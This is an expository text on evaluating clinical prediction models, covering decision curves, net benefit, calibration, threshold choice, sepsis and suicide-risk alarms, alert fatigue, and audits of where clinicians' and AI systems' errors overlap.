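They then test an invented blood marker on 100 men with raised levels of prostate specific antigen (PSA), a protein that can signal prostate cancer. Biopsying all 100 finds 25 aggressive cancers but leads to 75 unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying only the men with a high marker level finds 22 of those cancers and leads to 50 unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 16.7 per 100 men for biopsying everyone and 16.4 for using the marker. The marker is better only at thresholds above about 11%, so it suits some reasonable patients and doctors but not others. If a marker had the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable thresholds, the clinic would not have to agree on an exact one.

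### Putting current practice on the graph

At a 10% threshold, the model in the running example has a net benefit of 45 per 1,000, compared with 50 for current practice and zero for both treating everyone and treating no one. A graph that left out current practice would make the model look excellent, and a clinic that adopted the model because of that graph would be worse off.

Hoessly notes that researchers typically compare a model's net benefit with that of treating everyone and treating no one. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Decision Curve Analysis*, a website with software for the method, describes those two as the default comparisons. The method is now very common, with more than 1,500 papers using the phrase "decision curve analysis" in their abstracts in 2022, according to *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis*.

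Sometimes current practice is one of the two defaults. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues point out that urologists routinely biopsy every man with a raised PSA, so a new test for those men has to beat treating everyone. Men with a low PSA do not normally have a biopsy, so a test for them has to beat treating no one. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (2026) examines whether patients being considered for a CT scan of the heart's arteries should go straight to an invasive procedure, and compares its model with sending all of them and sending none. Sending none is probably close to current practice for these patients, so that comparison is useful.

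More often, clinicians already flag only some patients, as in the running example, and neither default resembles that. A researcher can add a line for current practice by recording which of the same patients the clinicians flagged, counting the true and false positives, and applying the same formula. Patients who never saw a clinician, or saw one too late, count as not flagged. The hard part is finding out what happened to the patients nobody flagged.

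One study of suspected lung clots in Sanders and colleagues' review compared doctors' judgement with the PERC checklist, which was right much less often than the doctors but missed far fewer clots. Per 1,000 patients, the published sensitivities and specificities imply that the checklist finds about 17 more clots than the doctors do and raises about 410 more false alarms. If the threshold is the risk at which a doctor would order a scan, the checklist is better than the doctors' judgement at thresholds below about 4% and better than flagging everyone at thresholds above about 1%. A doctor who would order a scan at a 2% risk should therefore prefer the checklist, and one who would wait for 10% should not.

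A new model can also be compared with an established one. Vickers and colleagues (2016) cite a British comparison of QRISK, which predicts heart disease and stroke, with the older Framingham model. QRISK had the higher net benefit. At one widely used cut-off, Framingham's net benefit was zero or negative, so doctors using it at that cut-off did no better than if they had treated nobody.

### What poor calibration does

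Choosing a cut-off from harms and benefits works only if about 10% of the patients given a predicted risk of 10% turn out to be cases, and likewise for other predicted risks. In the earlier example, a blood test sorted 100 patients into 50 with a 2% risk and 50 with a 38% risk. At a threshold of 10%, a well-calibrated model flags the second group, finds 19 cases and raises 31 false alarms. Its net benefit is 19 − 31/9, or about 15.6 per 100 patients.

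If the model's estimates are a quarter of what they should be, giving the two groups risks of 0.5% and 9.5%, it flags nobody and scores zero, whereas flagging everyone would score about 11. Overestimates do harm at higher thresholds. If the treatment is dangerous enough to require a 50% risk and the model puts the second group's risk at 60%, the clinic treats all 50 patients in that group and scores 19 − 31 = −12, which is worse than treating no one. All three versions of the model rank the patients in the same order, so they have the same AUC.

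According to Hoessly, a model that underestimates risks can do worse than treating everyone, usually at thresholds below the base rate, and one that overestimates risks can do worse than treating no one, usually at thresholds above the base rate.

Recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks to fit observed frequencies, can undo much of this harm. In *Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma* (2026), a model uses brain scans to predict a chemical change in aggressive brain tumours. At a threshold of 57.5%, recalibration raised the model's net benefit from 0.143 to 0.264, or about 12 more net true positives per 100 patients, without any new information about the patients. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, suggest adding a line to the graph for the highest net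 benefit the model could reach through recalibration alone. A hospital could then see whether a poorly performing model needs new data or only recalibration.

### Who chooses the threshold

Net benefit depends on how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more case, and people disagree about that number. In their 2016 paper, Vickers and colleagues argue that researchers don't need to find the correct risk threshold for acting, only a range that includes any threshold a sensible person would choose. They add that if doctors have no idea what risk would justify action, a predicted risk is no use to them and there is nothing to evaluate.

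This argument is a convincing defence of the arithmetic, because a clinic that refuses to state an exchange rate still applies one whenever it acts on a prediction, but it is less convincing about who should set the range. Vickers and colleagues think that patients need not take part directly, because the range already allows for different preferences. In their example, the urologist allows for patients who dislike medical procedures by imagining what they would prefer. Wynants and colleagues point out that physicians' valuations tend to differ from those of patients, whose valuations ultimately matter more. In the running example, doctors who considered only thresholds from 5% to 15% would keep current practice, which would be the wrong choice if their patients' thresholds were between 20% and 30%.

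Expert bodies also disagree about thresholds. Wynants and colleagues report that in 2013 two American heart associations lowered the accepted thresholds for preventing cardiovascular disease, and that a later government-backed task force raised the threshold again. Some thresholds are based more on convenience than on weighing harms. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) explains that guideline writers prefer round numbers because clinicians can remember them, and that a patient who falls between the round number and the best threshold faces extra risk.

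Researchers can at least state the decision and fix the range of thresholds before they look at the results. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) does both. The decision is whether to send a sample for expert review or further tissue tests, and the range is 5% to 30%, so a missed cancer counts as much as 19 unnecessary referrals at the lowest threshold and about 2.3 at the highest. *A Systematic Review of the Literature Demonstrates Some Errors* (Capogrosso, 2019) examined published decision curves and found that 92% of studies interpreted them correctly and 81% clearly stated the clinical decision. Readers of the other 19% have little basis for judging whether the thresholds are reasonable.

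### When patients have different thresholds

Two patients with the same risk can reasonably make different choices. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this in the treatment threshold by multiplying the treatment's harm by how bad the patient considers that harm compared with the disease. Someone who considers a stroke twice as bad as a heart attack would take the heart drug described earlier only above a 20% risk, not at 10%.

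These differences do not affect the choice if one method is best across the whole range of thresholds, but they do in the running example. Suppose half the patients have a threshold of 10% and half 25%, and each method works equally well in both halves. If the clinic knows each patient's preference, it should use current practice for the first half and the model for the second, which gives an average net benefit of 42.5 per 1,000. If it has to use one method for everybody, the average is (50 + 30)/2 = 40 for current practice and (45 + 35)/2 = 40 for the model, so the two appear tied.

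*The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2024) shows that averaging net benefit across patients implicitly assumes that finding a case is worth the same to all of them and that only the harm of a false alarm varies. This is because net benefit is measured in units of true positives. But thresholds may also differ because the treatment works better for some people. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are less effective in certain groups, for example.

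Suppose instead that a false alarm is equally bad for everyone and the value of finding a case varies. It then makes sense to score both methods in units of false alarms. At the 10% threshold, each true positive is worth nine false alarms, so current practice scores 9 × 60 − 90 = 450 and the model scores 9 × 50 − 45 = 405. At the 25% threshold, each true positive is worth three, and the scores are 90 and 105. Current practice now has the higher average, 270 against 255 for the model, although the patients' thresholds and the predictions have not changed. To choose one method for a mixed group, the clinic must therefore also know how much is at stake for each kind of patient.

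### One score, several decisions

A doctor may use a single QRISK score to decide whether to recommend exercise, refer a smoker for help with quitting, prescribe statins and see the patient more often. Each action has its own threshold. Their net benefits cannot be added directly, because a true positive for statins is not worth the same as a true positive for lifestyle advice. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore weight each net benefit by how much disease the action prevents, so if a lifestyle programme prevents half as much disease as statins do, its net benefit counts for half as much.

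When there are too many possible actions to list, the researchers weight every threshold by its importance, add up the results, and call the total the continuous net benefit. They tried this on two models built from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. One model used only four facts that patients can easily supply, such as age and smoking, and the other used more. For general management apart from statins, the simpler model scored 7.7 per 100 people and the fuller one 8.2. The researchers chose the weights after talking to a clinician, and talking to another might have led to different weights. They recommend the measure as a supplement to decision curves, and advise against using one model for two distinct decisions if a different model is better for each.

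Computer scientists had already developed a similar graph, the cost curve, which shows losses where a decision curve shows gains. Millard and colleagues compared the two in detail, using a version called the Brier curve, in which

loss = 2 × [(1 − t) × missed cases/n + t × false alarms/n]

In the running example, the losses at a 10% threshold are 0.090 for current practice and 0.099 for the model. At 25% they are 0.105 and 0.0975. Lower is better, so the choices are the same as before. Millard and colleagues prove that this always happens at a single threshold, because

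net benefit = base rate − loss / (2 × (1 − t))

A hospital with one decision and one agreed threshold can therefore use either graph.

Decision curves and Brier curves can give different results when averaged across thresholds. Decision curves hold the value of a true positive fixed and increase the harm of a false alarm as the threshold rises, while Brier curves hold the sum of the two fixed. For the clinic with half its patients at each threshold, the model and current practice tied on net benefit, but current practice had a slightly lower average loss (0.0975 against 0.09825). Millard and colleagues conclude that neither convention is right in general. In prostate screening, for instance, older men have fewer years to lose from a missed cancer and are more likely to have complications from a biopsy, so both harms change with age, seldom in the way that either convention requires.

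This also helps settle an earlier dispute about the Brier score, which measures squared error and equals the area under the Brier curve. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected in 2017 that the score averages over thresholds no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues agree and propose averaging only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%.

### Harms that the formula leaves out

Net benefit counts the consequences of correct and mistaken flags, but not the burden of using the model itself. In 2016, Vickers and colleagues suggested asking clinicians the maximum number of patients they would put through the test a model requires to find one case, if the test were always right. If the answer is 30 scans per cancer, the analyst subtracts 1/30, or 0.033, from the model's net benefit at every threshold. In the running example, the model's lead of five per 1,000 at a 25% threshold would disappear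 if the model needed a blood test that clinicians would give to at most 200 people to find one case.

False alarms can also harm people who were never flagged. Wynants and colleagues note that where waiting lists are long, unnecessary referrals delay treatment for patients who need it, so false alarms should be weighted more heavily there. A threshold chosen for a hospital with short waiting lists may be too low for one with long waiting lists, even if both use the same model on similar patients.

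Missed cases and false alarms are hardest to weigh when nobody has decided how a high-risk flag will be used. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a model that predicts which patients in neurological intensive care will die in hospital. Its net benefit appeared higher than that of treating everyone or treating no one. But when the researchers tested it on outside data, nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk survived to discharge.

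The paper warns that such predictions could lead doctors to give up on patients too early, and that nobody should use the cut-off to limit treatment. In principle, the formula can include this harm. If a flag led doctors to withdraw life support from someone who would have recovered, H would be very large and the threshold would be close to 100%. If it led only to closer monitoring, H would be small and a low threshold could be reasonable. The model's net benefit therefore has no definite meaning until a hospital specifies how it will use the flag.

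## Rare conditions, where most alarms are false

When a condition is rare, most alarms from even a good model will be false. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 100 (1%) will have a dangerous event, and uses a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The model flags 80 of those 100 patients, but it also flags 10% of the other 9,900, or 990. Only 80 of the 1,070 alarms are true, so the positive predictive value is 7.5%, and staff who answer every alarm will find about 12 false ones for each real case.

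The same model would have a positive predictive value of 47% if 10% of the patients were going to have the event. The effect of the base rate is easiest to see in odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The ratio on the right is the positive likelihood ratio, which here is 0.8/0.1 = 8. The odds before the alarm are 1 to 99, so the odds after it are 8 to 99. Better sensitivity would hardly change this. A model that caught all 100 cases and still raised 990 false alarms would have a positive predictive value of 9%. Keeping sensitivity at 80% but raising specificity from 90% to 99% would lift the value to 45%, because there would be 891 fewer false alarms.

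Accuracy is again a poor guide, since the model is right about 89.9% of the patients and flagging nobody would be right about 99%.

### When a mostly false alarm is worth answering

The threshold probability t, which weighs the gain B of acting on a true case against the harm H of acting on a false one, gives a better test. Acting on every alarm is better than doing nothing exactly when the positive predictive value (PPV) is above t, because the PPV is the average risk of the flagged patients. Hoessly also writes net benefit in a form that separates the number of alarms from their quality:

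net benefit = share of patients flagged × (PPV − t) / (1 − t)

If an alarm prompts a second look by a nurse, which seems worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 2%, the net benefit is about 60 per 10,000 patients. If it prompts treatment with a drug whose serious side effects make it worthwhile only above a 20% risk, the net benefit is about −168 per 10,000, and the hospital would do better to ignore the model.

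The second look can also make the drug worthwhile. Suppose the nurse's check has the same sensitivity and specificity as the model, and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Of the 1,070 flagged patients, the nurse also flags 64 who will have the event and 99 who won't. The PPV in this smaller group is 39%, well above the 20% needed to justify the drug. The nurse and the model would probably share some mistakes, so the real figure would be lower.

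The gain B may be much smaller than the harm of the event itself. A response that prevents one death in ten has a tenth of the value of one that prevents them all. If a response prevents none, B is zero and the threshold is 100%, so even a model that was always right would not justify the response.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is well suited to an alarm because delaying treatment is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites studies in which each hour of delay was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems. The model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes.

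Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the first version by 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published an independent test covering 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays, and the model flagged 18%. Its sensitivity was 33% and its PPV 12%, as *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* also reports. Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged stays, or one in 38, involved sepsis that doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics. This ratio is a better guide than the PPV to what the model could add to current practice. Epic had claimed greater accuracy, but its analysis used billing codes to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that the team thought this definition too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, though Epic's analysis was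 not wrong.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were running it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. They set each system's cut-off to give a sensitivity of 60%.

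| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV, per hospital stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version was better than the old one everywhere. At the same sensitivity, the old version's PPV ranged from 7% to 14%. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, but MetroHealth's alarms were more often correct because the model had a much higher specificity there. A hospital therefore cannot calculate its PPV from its own base rate and another hospital's results.

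The sensitivity of 60% somewhat overstates the share of sepsis cases the model catches. The model is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all the cases there. The definition of sepsis also required cultures and antibiotics, so it excluded patients whose sepsis was never treated.

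The last row of the table looks much worse than the row above it because a patient can set off many alerts in one stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues measured the difference at three hospitals near Boston, where the new version was running without showing its scores to staff (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). Counting each stay once, the PPV was 14.5%, or six false alarms for each true one. Counting each prediction separately, it was about 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one. Part of the gap comes from the definition of a false alarm, since an alert nine hours before sepsis counted as false when the researchers looked only eight hours ahead.

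Which PPV to compare with the threshold depends on how staff respond to an alert. It is the PPV per stay if an alert puts the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, and the PPV per alert if each alert sends a nurse to the bedside.

A rough calculation shows how much the hospital's response to an alarm matters. About one in ten of the sepsis patients in Wong and colleagues' study died in hospital. Suppose an alarm brings treatment forward by three hours and this lowers the risk of death by 12%, based on the estimate of 4% an hour. Each true alarm then saves about 0.012 lives. With 24 false alarms for each true one, the hospital responds to about 2,000 false alarms per life saved. Most hospitals would accept 2,000 extra bedside checks to save a life, but they might hesitate to give 2,000 unnecessary courses of strong antibiotics. The calculation also favours the model, because it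 assumes that nobody would otherwise have noticed the sepsis sooner and that delay itself caused the extra deaths among patients treated later.

A randomised trial of a simpler alert found signs of both benefit and harm. The trial, SCREEN, appeared in 2025 and covered 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals, according to a summary by Critical Care Reviews. The alert used a simple rule rather than a machine-learning model, and went off when a patient had at least two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Wards switched in random order from silent alerts to visible ones. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% with silent ones, but after adjusting for differences between wards and periods, the researchers estimated a 15% lower risk of death with visible alerts.

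That estimate depends heavily on the adjustment, because the trial ran during the pandemic and more of the patients on wards with visible alerts had COVID-19. New gut infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which antibiotics can trigger, rose from 0.5% to 0.6% of patients, and new dialysis or similar kidney treatment rose from 3.6% to 4.5%. If the alerts caused those increases, H should include them.

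Smaller trials of machine-learning and other electronic alerts mostly show faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a Thai trial in which a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. In another trial, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital.

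Results from routine use are less consistent. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) examines four English hospital trusts that had introduced simpler digital alerts. Mortality among patients with serious infections fell in all four, but after adjusting for existing trends and changes in the patients, the researchers found a statistically significant fall associated with the alerts in only one.

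### Predicting suicide

Suicide is so rare, even among patients in psychiatric care, that the base rate matters more than almost any improvement to the model. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies of models that predict suicide or self-harm serious enough for hospital treatment. Specificity was 91% to 95%, sensitivity was 45% to 82%, and the PPV was 6% to 17%.

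The researchers then calculated the PPV over one year for a model with a positive likelihood ratio of 10. For suicide in the general population, with a base rate of 0.01%, the PPV would be 0.1%. Among people who had left hospital after self-harm, it would be 17% for suicide, with a base rate of 2%, and 66% for repeated self-harm, with a base rate of 16%. Some published models look far better because their developers tested them on samples in which half the people were cases. In such a sample, the same likelihood ratio gives a PPV of 91%.

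The largest working example is REACH VET, a programme of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Each month a model ranks the VA's patients by suicide risk, and the programme flags the top 0.1% at each facility. It has flagged more than 130,000 veterans since 2017, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) applied the original model to records from five months of 2018. Each month the model flagged about 6,276 of 6.3 million patients, of whom 3.4 on average died by suicide in the next 30 days, a PPV of 0.054%. It had not flagged 98.1% of the patients who died by suicide, but the suicide rate was 19 times higher among flagged patients than among the others.

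Even a perfect model could not have had a PPV above 2.8%, because the list had 6,276 patients and only about 179 patients a month died by suicide. PPV also depends on the outcome and the length of follow-up. For suicide attempts and deaths combined, it was 5.2%. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, found that 0.28% of flagged patients died by suicide within six months. A programme that prevents a suicide also makes a true alarm look false. Harris and colleagues think this made little difference to their figures, because evaluations had found no effect on deaths.

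The response to a flag is mild. A coordinator tells the veteran's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the veteran. The clinician may also offer more support or help writing a safety plan, which sets out what to do in a crisis. By September 2021, clinicians were reviewing the care of 99% of flagged patients, according to slides by McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*.

To estimate the programme's effect, McCarthy and colleagues compared changes among flagged patients with changes among those just below the cut-off, and with similar groups from before the programme began. Flagged patients were more likely to receive a new safety plan, had fewer psychiatric admissions, and were 5% less likely to have a recorded suicide attempt. The study detected no effect on deaths. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (2025), Dent, Cooper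 and McCarthy extended the follow-up to two years and again detected no effect on suicide, but their estimate was compatible with anything from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. They calculated that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year.

If the programme prevents 10% of suicides among the patients it flags, then at a six-month suicide rate of 0.28% it would prevent one death for roughly every 3,600 patients flagged. Preventing one death seems to justify that many care reviews and phone calls, even before counting any attempts prevented. Compulsory admission to hospital would be indefensible on the same evidence, since more than 99% of the people confined would not have died by suicide in those six months. So the main uncertainty about REACH VET is whether the reviews and calls prevent suicides, and a somewhat better PPV would not resolve it.

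Spittal and colleagues conclude that such models are too inaccurate either to screen people or to decide who gets treatment. They recommend assessing the needs of everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm and offering them all effective aftercare. The arithmetic supports this recommendation. Even if a model halved the odds of repeat self-harm for patients it did not flag, about 9% of them would still harm themselves again within a year, which is too high a risk to justify withholding help.

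The conclusion goes too far if it is meant to cover all uses, because it sets no threshold for any particular response. The VA cannot review the care of six million people every month, so it is sensible to start with a group that a model finds has 19 times the usual risk. The danger is that clinicians will treat everyone else as safe. The VA switched to a new algorithm, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that the new algorithm uses 650 predictors and identifies more cases, but gives no PPV.

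### Alert fatigue

These calculations hold only if clinicians respond to the alarms. After enough false ones, they may stop responding and miss the true ones too, a problem known as alert fatigue. Karin Molander, an emergency physician who chaired the nonprofit Sepsis Alliance, told Scientific American that some sepsis programs raised so many false alarms that staff were turning alerts off without acknowledging them.

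How often staff respond to alarms varies widely between systems. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that staff evaluated almost 90% of the warnings from one sepsis system, TREWS, whose developers put the usual figure for other systems at 6% to 45%. If a model flags 80% of cases and staff answer 6% of its alarms, regardless of which are true, they respond to alarms for only about 5% of cases.

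This can be added to the formula for net benefit. Let a be the share of alarms that staff answer, and c the cost of one interruption, measured as a fraction of the value of a true positive. If staff are as likely to answer a false alarm as a true one, then

net benefit = share flagged × [a × (PPV − t) / (1 − t) − c]

The share of alarms that staff answer, a, tends to fall as the number of alarms rises. In the earlier example of a hospital with 10,000 patients and a nurse's second look at a threshold of 2%, the original cut-off gives 80 true alarms and 990 false ones. Suppose a stricter cut-off would give 60 and 300. If staff answered every alarm, the original cut-off would be slightly better, with a net benefit of 60 per 10,000 patients against 54. But if they answer 60% of alarms at the original cut-off and 90% at the stricter one, the stricter one reaches 54 of the patients who will have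 the event and the original reaches 48, even though the original is more sensitive. The net benefit is then 48 for the stricter cut-off and 36 for the original, or 48 and 34 if each interruption counts as a harm 1/500 the size of the benefit of a true positive.

Hospitals can measure most of these quantities. Running the model silently, as the Boston-area hospitals did, shows how many alarms each nurse would receive per shift and how many would be true. Once the alarms are visible, the hospital can log how many alarms staff answer and how quickly, and compare the responses to true and false alarms. If staff mostly ignore the false ones, the formula is too pessimistic. Using different cut-offs on different wards, preferably assigned at random, would show how fast the response rate falls as the number of alarms rises. A high response rate does not prove good judgement, since staff may also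 follow false alarms too readily.

Many hospitals try to reduce alert fatigue by silencing further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alerts but leave most of the remaining ones false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same policy, the model's AUC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which silences the alerts closer to its onset. A hospital that plans to silence alerts should therefore test the model with the silencing switched on.

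Staff also have to divide their attention among alarms from different systems. Honeyford and colleagues' interviews suggested that sepsis alerts worked better when they did not compete with other alert systems. If a new model adds 20 alarms to a nurse's shift and the nurse then answers fewer alarms about falling blood pressure, the patients harmed may never appear in an evaluation of the new model. A hospital should measure responses to the older alarms before and after introducing the model, and count any decline against it.

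## Which patients the model gets wrong

In the running example, switching from current practice to the model cuts errors from 130 to 95 per 1,000 patients, a net reduction of 35. The switch affects many more than 35 patients, because current practice would have been right about some of the 95 the model gets wrong.

The clinic can count them only by applying both methods to the same patients. Suppose it does so and finds the following:

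| | Ill patients missed | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors (both wrong) | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Clinician-only errors (only current practice wrong) | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Model-only errors (only the model wrong) | 25 | 20 | 45 |

Switching to the model makes no difference to the 50 patients both methods get wrong. The model gets 80 patients right whom current practice gets wrong, and gets 45 wrong whom current practice gets right. Of the 80, 65 are healthy people who avoid a false alarm and 15 are ill people who gain a diagnosis. Of the 45, 25 are ill people whose diagnosis is missed. Switching would therefore reduce the total number of errors by 35 but miss ten more ill people.

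The error totals don't determine these numbers. With the same 130 errors under current practice and 95 under the model, the model could be wrong about as few as ten patients whom current practice gets right, if the errors overlapped as much as possible, or as many as 95, if they never overlapped. Accuracy and net benefit would be the same either way, but the difference may matter a good deal to whether the switch is permissible.

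If the model replaces current practice, more overlap between their errors means fewer newly failed patients, but if it works alongside clinicians, less overlap is better because each can catch what the other misses. A clinic that acted on a flag from either method would find 75 of the 100 ill patients and raise 110 false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit would be about 63 per 1,000 patients, compared with 50 for current practice and 45 for the model. At 25%, it would be about 38, compared with 30 for current practice and 35 for the model. These figures assume that clinicians would judge patients as they did before they had the model, which they may not.

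### The paired-error audit

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that each hospital draw up a table like this before it adopts a language model. A clinician records a diagnosis and a plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both answers against a standard it chose in advance. Each case goes into one of four cells: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong.

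In their invented example, a hospital audits 1,000 cases and finds clinician-only errors in 8.0%, model-only errors in 6.0% and shared errors in 1.5%. The clinicians are therefore wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, meaning that a clinician's mistake made the model no more or less likely to be wrong, the share of cases that both got wrong would be

0.095 × 0.075 = 0.0071, or 0.71%

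The model and the clinicians are both wrong in 1.5% of cases, 2.1 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The model is wrong in about 16% of the cases the clinicians get wrong and in under 7% of those they get right. It therefore corrects fewer of the clinicians' errors than its overall accuracy suggests, though it still corrects about 84% of them.

It is normal for even very different reasoners to make some of the same mistakes. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 independently written versions of a computer program through a million tests each. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The usual explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for any reasoner.

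In the running example, error rates of 13% and 9.5% would produce about 12 shared errors per 1,000 patients if the errors were independent, so the actual 50 seem to be about four times what chance would produce. But ill patients are harder for both methods. Current practice misses 40% of the 100 ill patients and the model misses 50%, so chance would produce 20 shared misses, not far below the actual 25. Among the 900 healthy patients, chance would produce 4.5 shared false alarms, and there are 25. The two methods' errors are close to independent for ill patients but not for healthy ones, and a single ratio for the whole clinic would hide this difference. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to report results separately for different kinds of case, with a stricter limit on overlap where an error could do serious harm.

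The audit needs a great many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as a possible rule, rejecting a model if it shares more than 1.2 times as many errors with clinicians as would be expected if their errors were independent, and treating the audit as too small if the margin of error includes that limit. At the error rates in their example, a model whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. An audit of 1,000 cases would contain only about seven shared errors, and a few more or fewer could easily be due to chance. Few hospitals could establish the right answer for 20,000 cases, let alone do so again each time the supplier updates the model.

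The audit also starts with patients whom a clinician has assessed, so it leaves out people who got care too late or not at all. Where such people are common, the audit understates what a model could add to current practice. A hospital has to do the audit before clinicians stop making their own judgements, because afterwards nobody can tell whether a clinician would have made the same error as the model.

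As of October 2026, Amoei and colleagues knew of no hospital that had published such a table for a language model on the hospital's own cases. The closest evidence comes from written cases and mammography.

### How much the errors overlap

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 2,133 written cases for which physicians had already supplied 40,762 lists of diagnoses. Individual physicians left the right diagnosis off their lists 49% of the time. The models left it off 34% to 54% of the time, and in 30% to 38% of those cases a physician had named it.

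*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim et al., 2023) tested a commercial AI system on 249,402 Danish screening examinations. Of the 2,033 cancers, the first radiologists to read each mammogram found 1,291, and the AI system, with its cut-off set to match their sensitivity, found 1,292. But the two disagreed about 23% of the cancers, so each must have found over 200 that the other missed.

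*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 cancers that appeared in the other breast of women who had already had breast cancer. On mammograms, the radiologists and the AI software both found 205 of these cancers, the software alone found 66, the radiologists alone found 38, and neither found 145.

The table shows the three sets of results on one scale. The figures for the written cases are for the model with the fewest misses. Those figures and the Danish ones are approximate because they were calculated from the published percentages.

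| | Only the human wrong | Only the AI wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases | 25% | 10% | 24% | 17% |
| Danish screening cancers | 12% | 12% | 25% | 13% |
| Cancers in the other breast | 15% | 8% | 32% | 19% |

Shared errors are 1.4 to 1.9 times as common as they would be if errors were independent, so all three systems would fail a limit of 1.2 on that ratio. Yet the AI correctly answered about half the written cases that a physician missed and caught nearly a third of the cancers that radiologists missed. A hospital that insisted on near-independence would turn down a good deal of help. Rather than the ratio, it seems better to consider how many patients the AI would help, weighed against how many it would newly fail and the harm to each.

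None of these figures applies directly to a clinic. The written cases came from a teaching platform whose editors may have favoured instructive ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the benefit they found from combining physicians with models as an upper bound. The Danish comparison probably favours the radiologists, because a cancer flagged by the AI alone counted as a cancer only if it was diagnosed within two years.

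In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) simulated replacing the second reader with Google's AI system for 115,973 women. With the AI, screening found 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that they had found, including 35 of the more dangerous kinds. These counts are from before the further review that settles disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), readers carried out that review at two London centres, and most of the extra detections disappeared.

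The language models that Zöller and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4, are now old, and newer ones may make fewer errors that physicians would catch. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 written cases. In 13, the model was right and most of the physicians were wrong. There was no case in which the model was wrong and most of the senior or mid-level physicians were right, though individual physicians may have done better than their group. Testing on rare diseases also favours a model that has read about all of them.

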